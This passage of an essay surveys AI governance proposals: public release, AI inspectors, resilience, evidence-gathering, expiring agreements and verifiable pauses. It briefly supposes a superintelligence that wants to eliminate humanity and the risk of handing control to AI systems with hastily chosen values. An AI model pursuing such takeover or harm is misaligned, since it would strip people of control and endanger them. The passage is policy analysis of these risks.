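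Barak's case for continued public release is more debatable. He argues that if companies trust their safety measures enough to use AI for national security or to train its successors, they should also be able to make it safe for the public. But a public system has to stay safe with a billion users, some of whom will try to misuse it, while an army can choose who uses its system. Barak acknowledges this but replies that failures in a closed system can go unnoticed for longer. That is a stronger reason to let outsiders inspect closed systems than to open them to everyone.

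He would give courts, legislators, the press and ordinary citizens strong AI of their own, to keep power in check without banning AI from government. He doesn't want to rely on AI that refuses to help with a coup, because it may have too little information about outside events to recognise one. An AI inspector could read far more secret documents than a person, and its operators could erase its memory afterwards. Such an inspector would help guard against abuse of power and would cost little compared with the AI itself, but it could do harm if the people being inspected controlled it.

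### Resilience and policies that reduce uncertainty

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they mainly recommend building resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. They favour stronger cyber defences, more technical expertise in government, and support for a free press. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, because such a policy is hard to enforce and makes everyone depend on organisations that could fail.

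Many people who expect faster change want many of the same preparations. Barak calls for defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses, and for sharing AI's economic benefits widely so that hardship doesn't destabilise politics. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) presents resilience as part of competing successfully in AI, so even a government that mainly wants to win has a reason to fund it.

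Resilience helps only with disasters that leave people able to recover, so it would do little against a superintelligence that wanted to eliminate humanity. Resilience measures such as spare hospital capacity and backup systems also cost money every year, including the years when nothing goes wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, for example by funding research on AI's risks and tracking how people use AI and how it fails. This appeals to people who otherwise disagree, since each side can expect the evidence to support it. The RAND review similarly recommends that organisations outside the AI companies test AI continually, because the best-known tests often become too easy within two years. It also recommends that companies measure how much of their own research AI does, since this may be the best early sign of very rapid progress.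 Companies may not want to share these figures unless their rivals do too, so governments or industry groups would have to arrange the sharing.

Britain's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several independent groups already do part of the testing. According to the review, governments and charities should expand this work, and yearly assessments would be too slow if AI could transform the world within a few years.

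Better evidence may still come too late to settle the dispute, because Narayanan, Kapoor and their critics make similar predictions about the period before strong AGI. Governments that wait for the evidence to favour one side could still be waiting when strong AGI arrives.

### Postponing what can't be undone

If people can't learn enough in time, they can try to avoid decisions that would be hard to reverse. One danger Forethought lists is handing control to AI systems with hastily chosen values. MacAskill has suggested making the first big agreements about a world with AGI explicitly temporary, so that they lapse unless people renew them. For example, an agreement about who owns resources in space could last twenty years.

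In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the US government to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes, and on keeping as many long-term options open as possible, rather than on winning the race to AGI or slowing it down. In the happier ending of CFG's Take-off scenario, people also keep their options open. Once they are rich and safe, they agree to decide what sort of future they want before committing to one.

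Expiry dates help most when a bad arrangement would otherwise last for centuries, and they have little downside beyond having to negotiate again. But they work only if the people who benefit from an arrangement can't refuse to give it up. A dictator with a loyal robot army, for example, could ignore an expiry date. And if a treaty banning a dangerous weapon lapses automatically, a single government could end the ban by refusing to renew it. It makes more sense for grants of power or property to expire by default, and for bans on something catastrophic to continue by default.

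Pausing AI development altogether would postpone more decisions, and it might give safety research time to catch up. Barak thinks this is the best reason for a pause, but he points out that "pause" could mean anything from not training larger systems to not using existing ones. If companies stopped developing new systems but kept selling old ones, they might compete harder for customers before the pause ended. A pause could also protect the leading companies from competition, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured countries that already had nuclear weapons.

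Enforcing an AI pause could create a new centre of power. In one ending of CFG's Arms race scenario, the United States and China agree to pause some military AI after a nuclear standoff, and international inspectors move into data centres and chip factories. Ordinary use becomes so hard to tell from military training that governments also restrict commercial AI. The inspectors gain authority with every crisis, and the European Union eventually argues that it needs its own advanced AI to do the checking. The United States and China agree, on the condition that they can inspect Europe's AI.

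Barak still thinks a pause that countries could verify should be an option, and he wants more research on how to verify it. He was pleasantly surprised that *AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's plan for a slowdown, included complete openness about research and wide access to AI. Those conditions would make it harder to use the pause to take power, though openness would also give attackers discoveries that a stricter pause might have kept from them.
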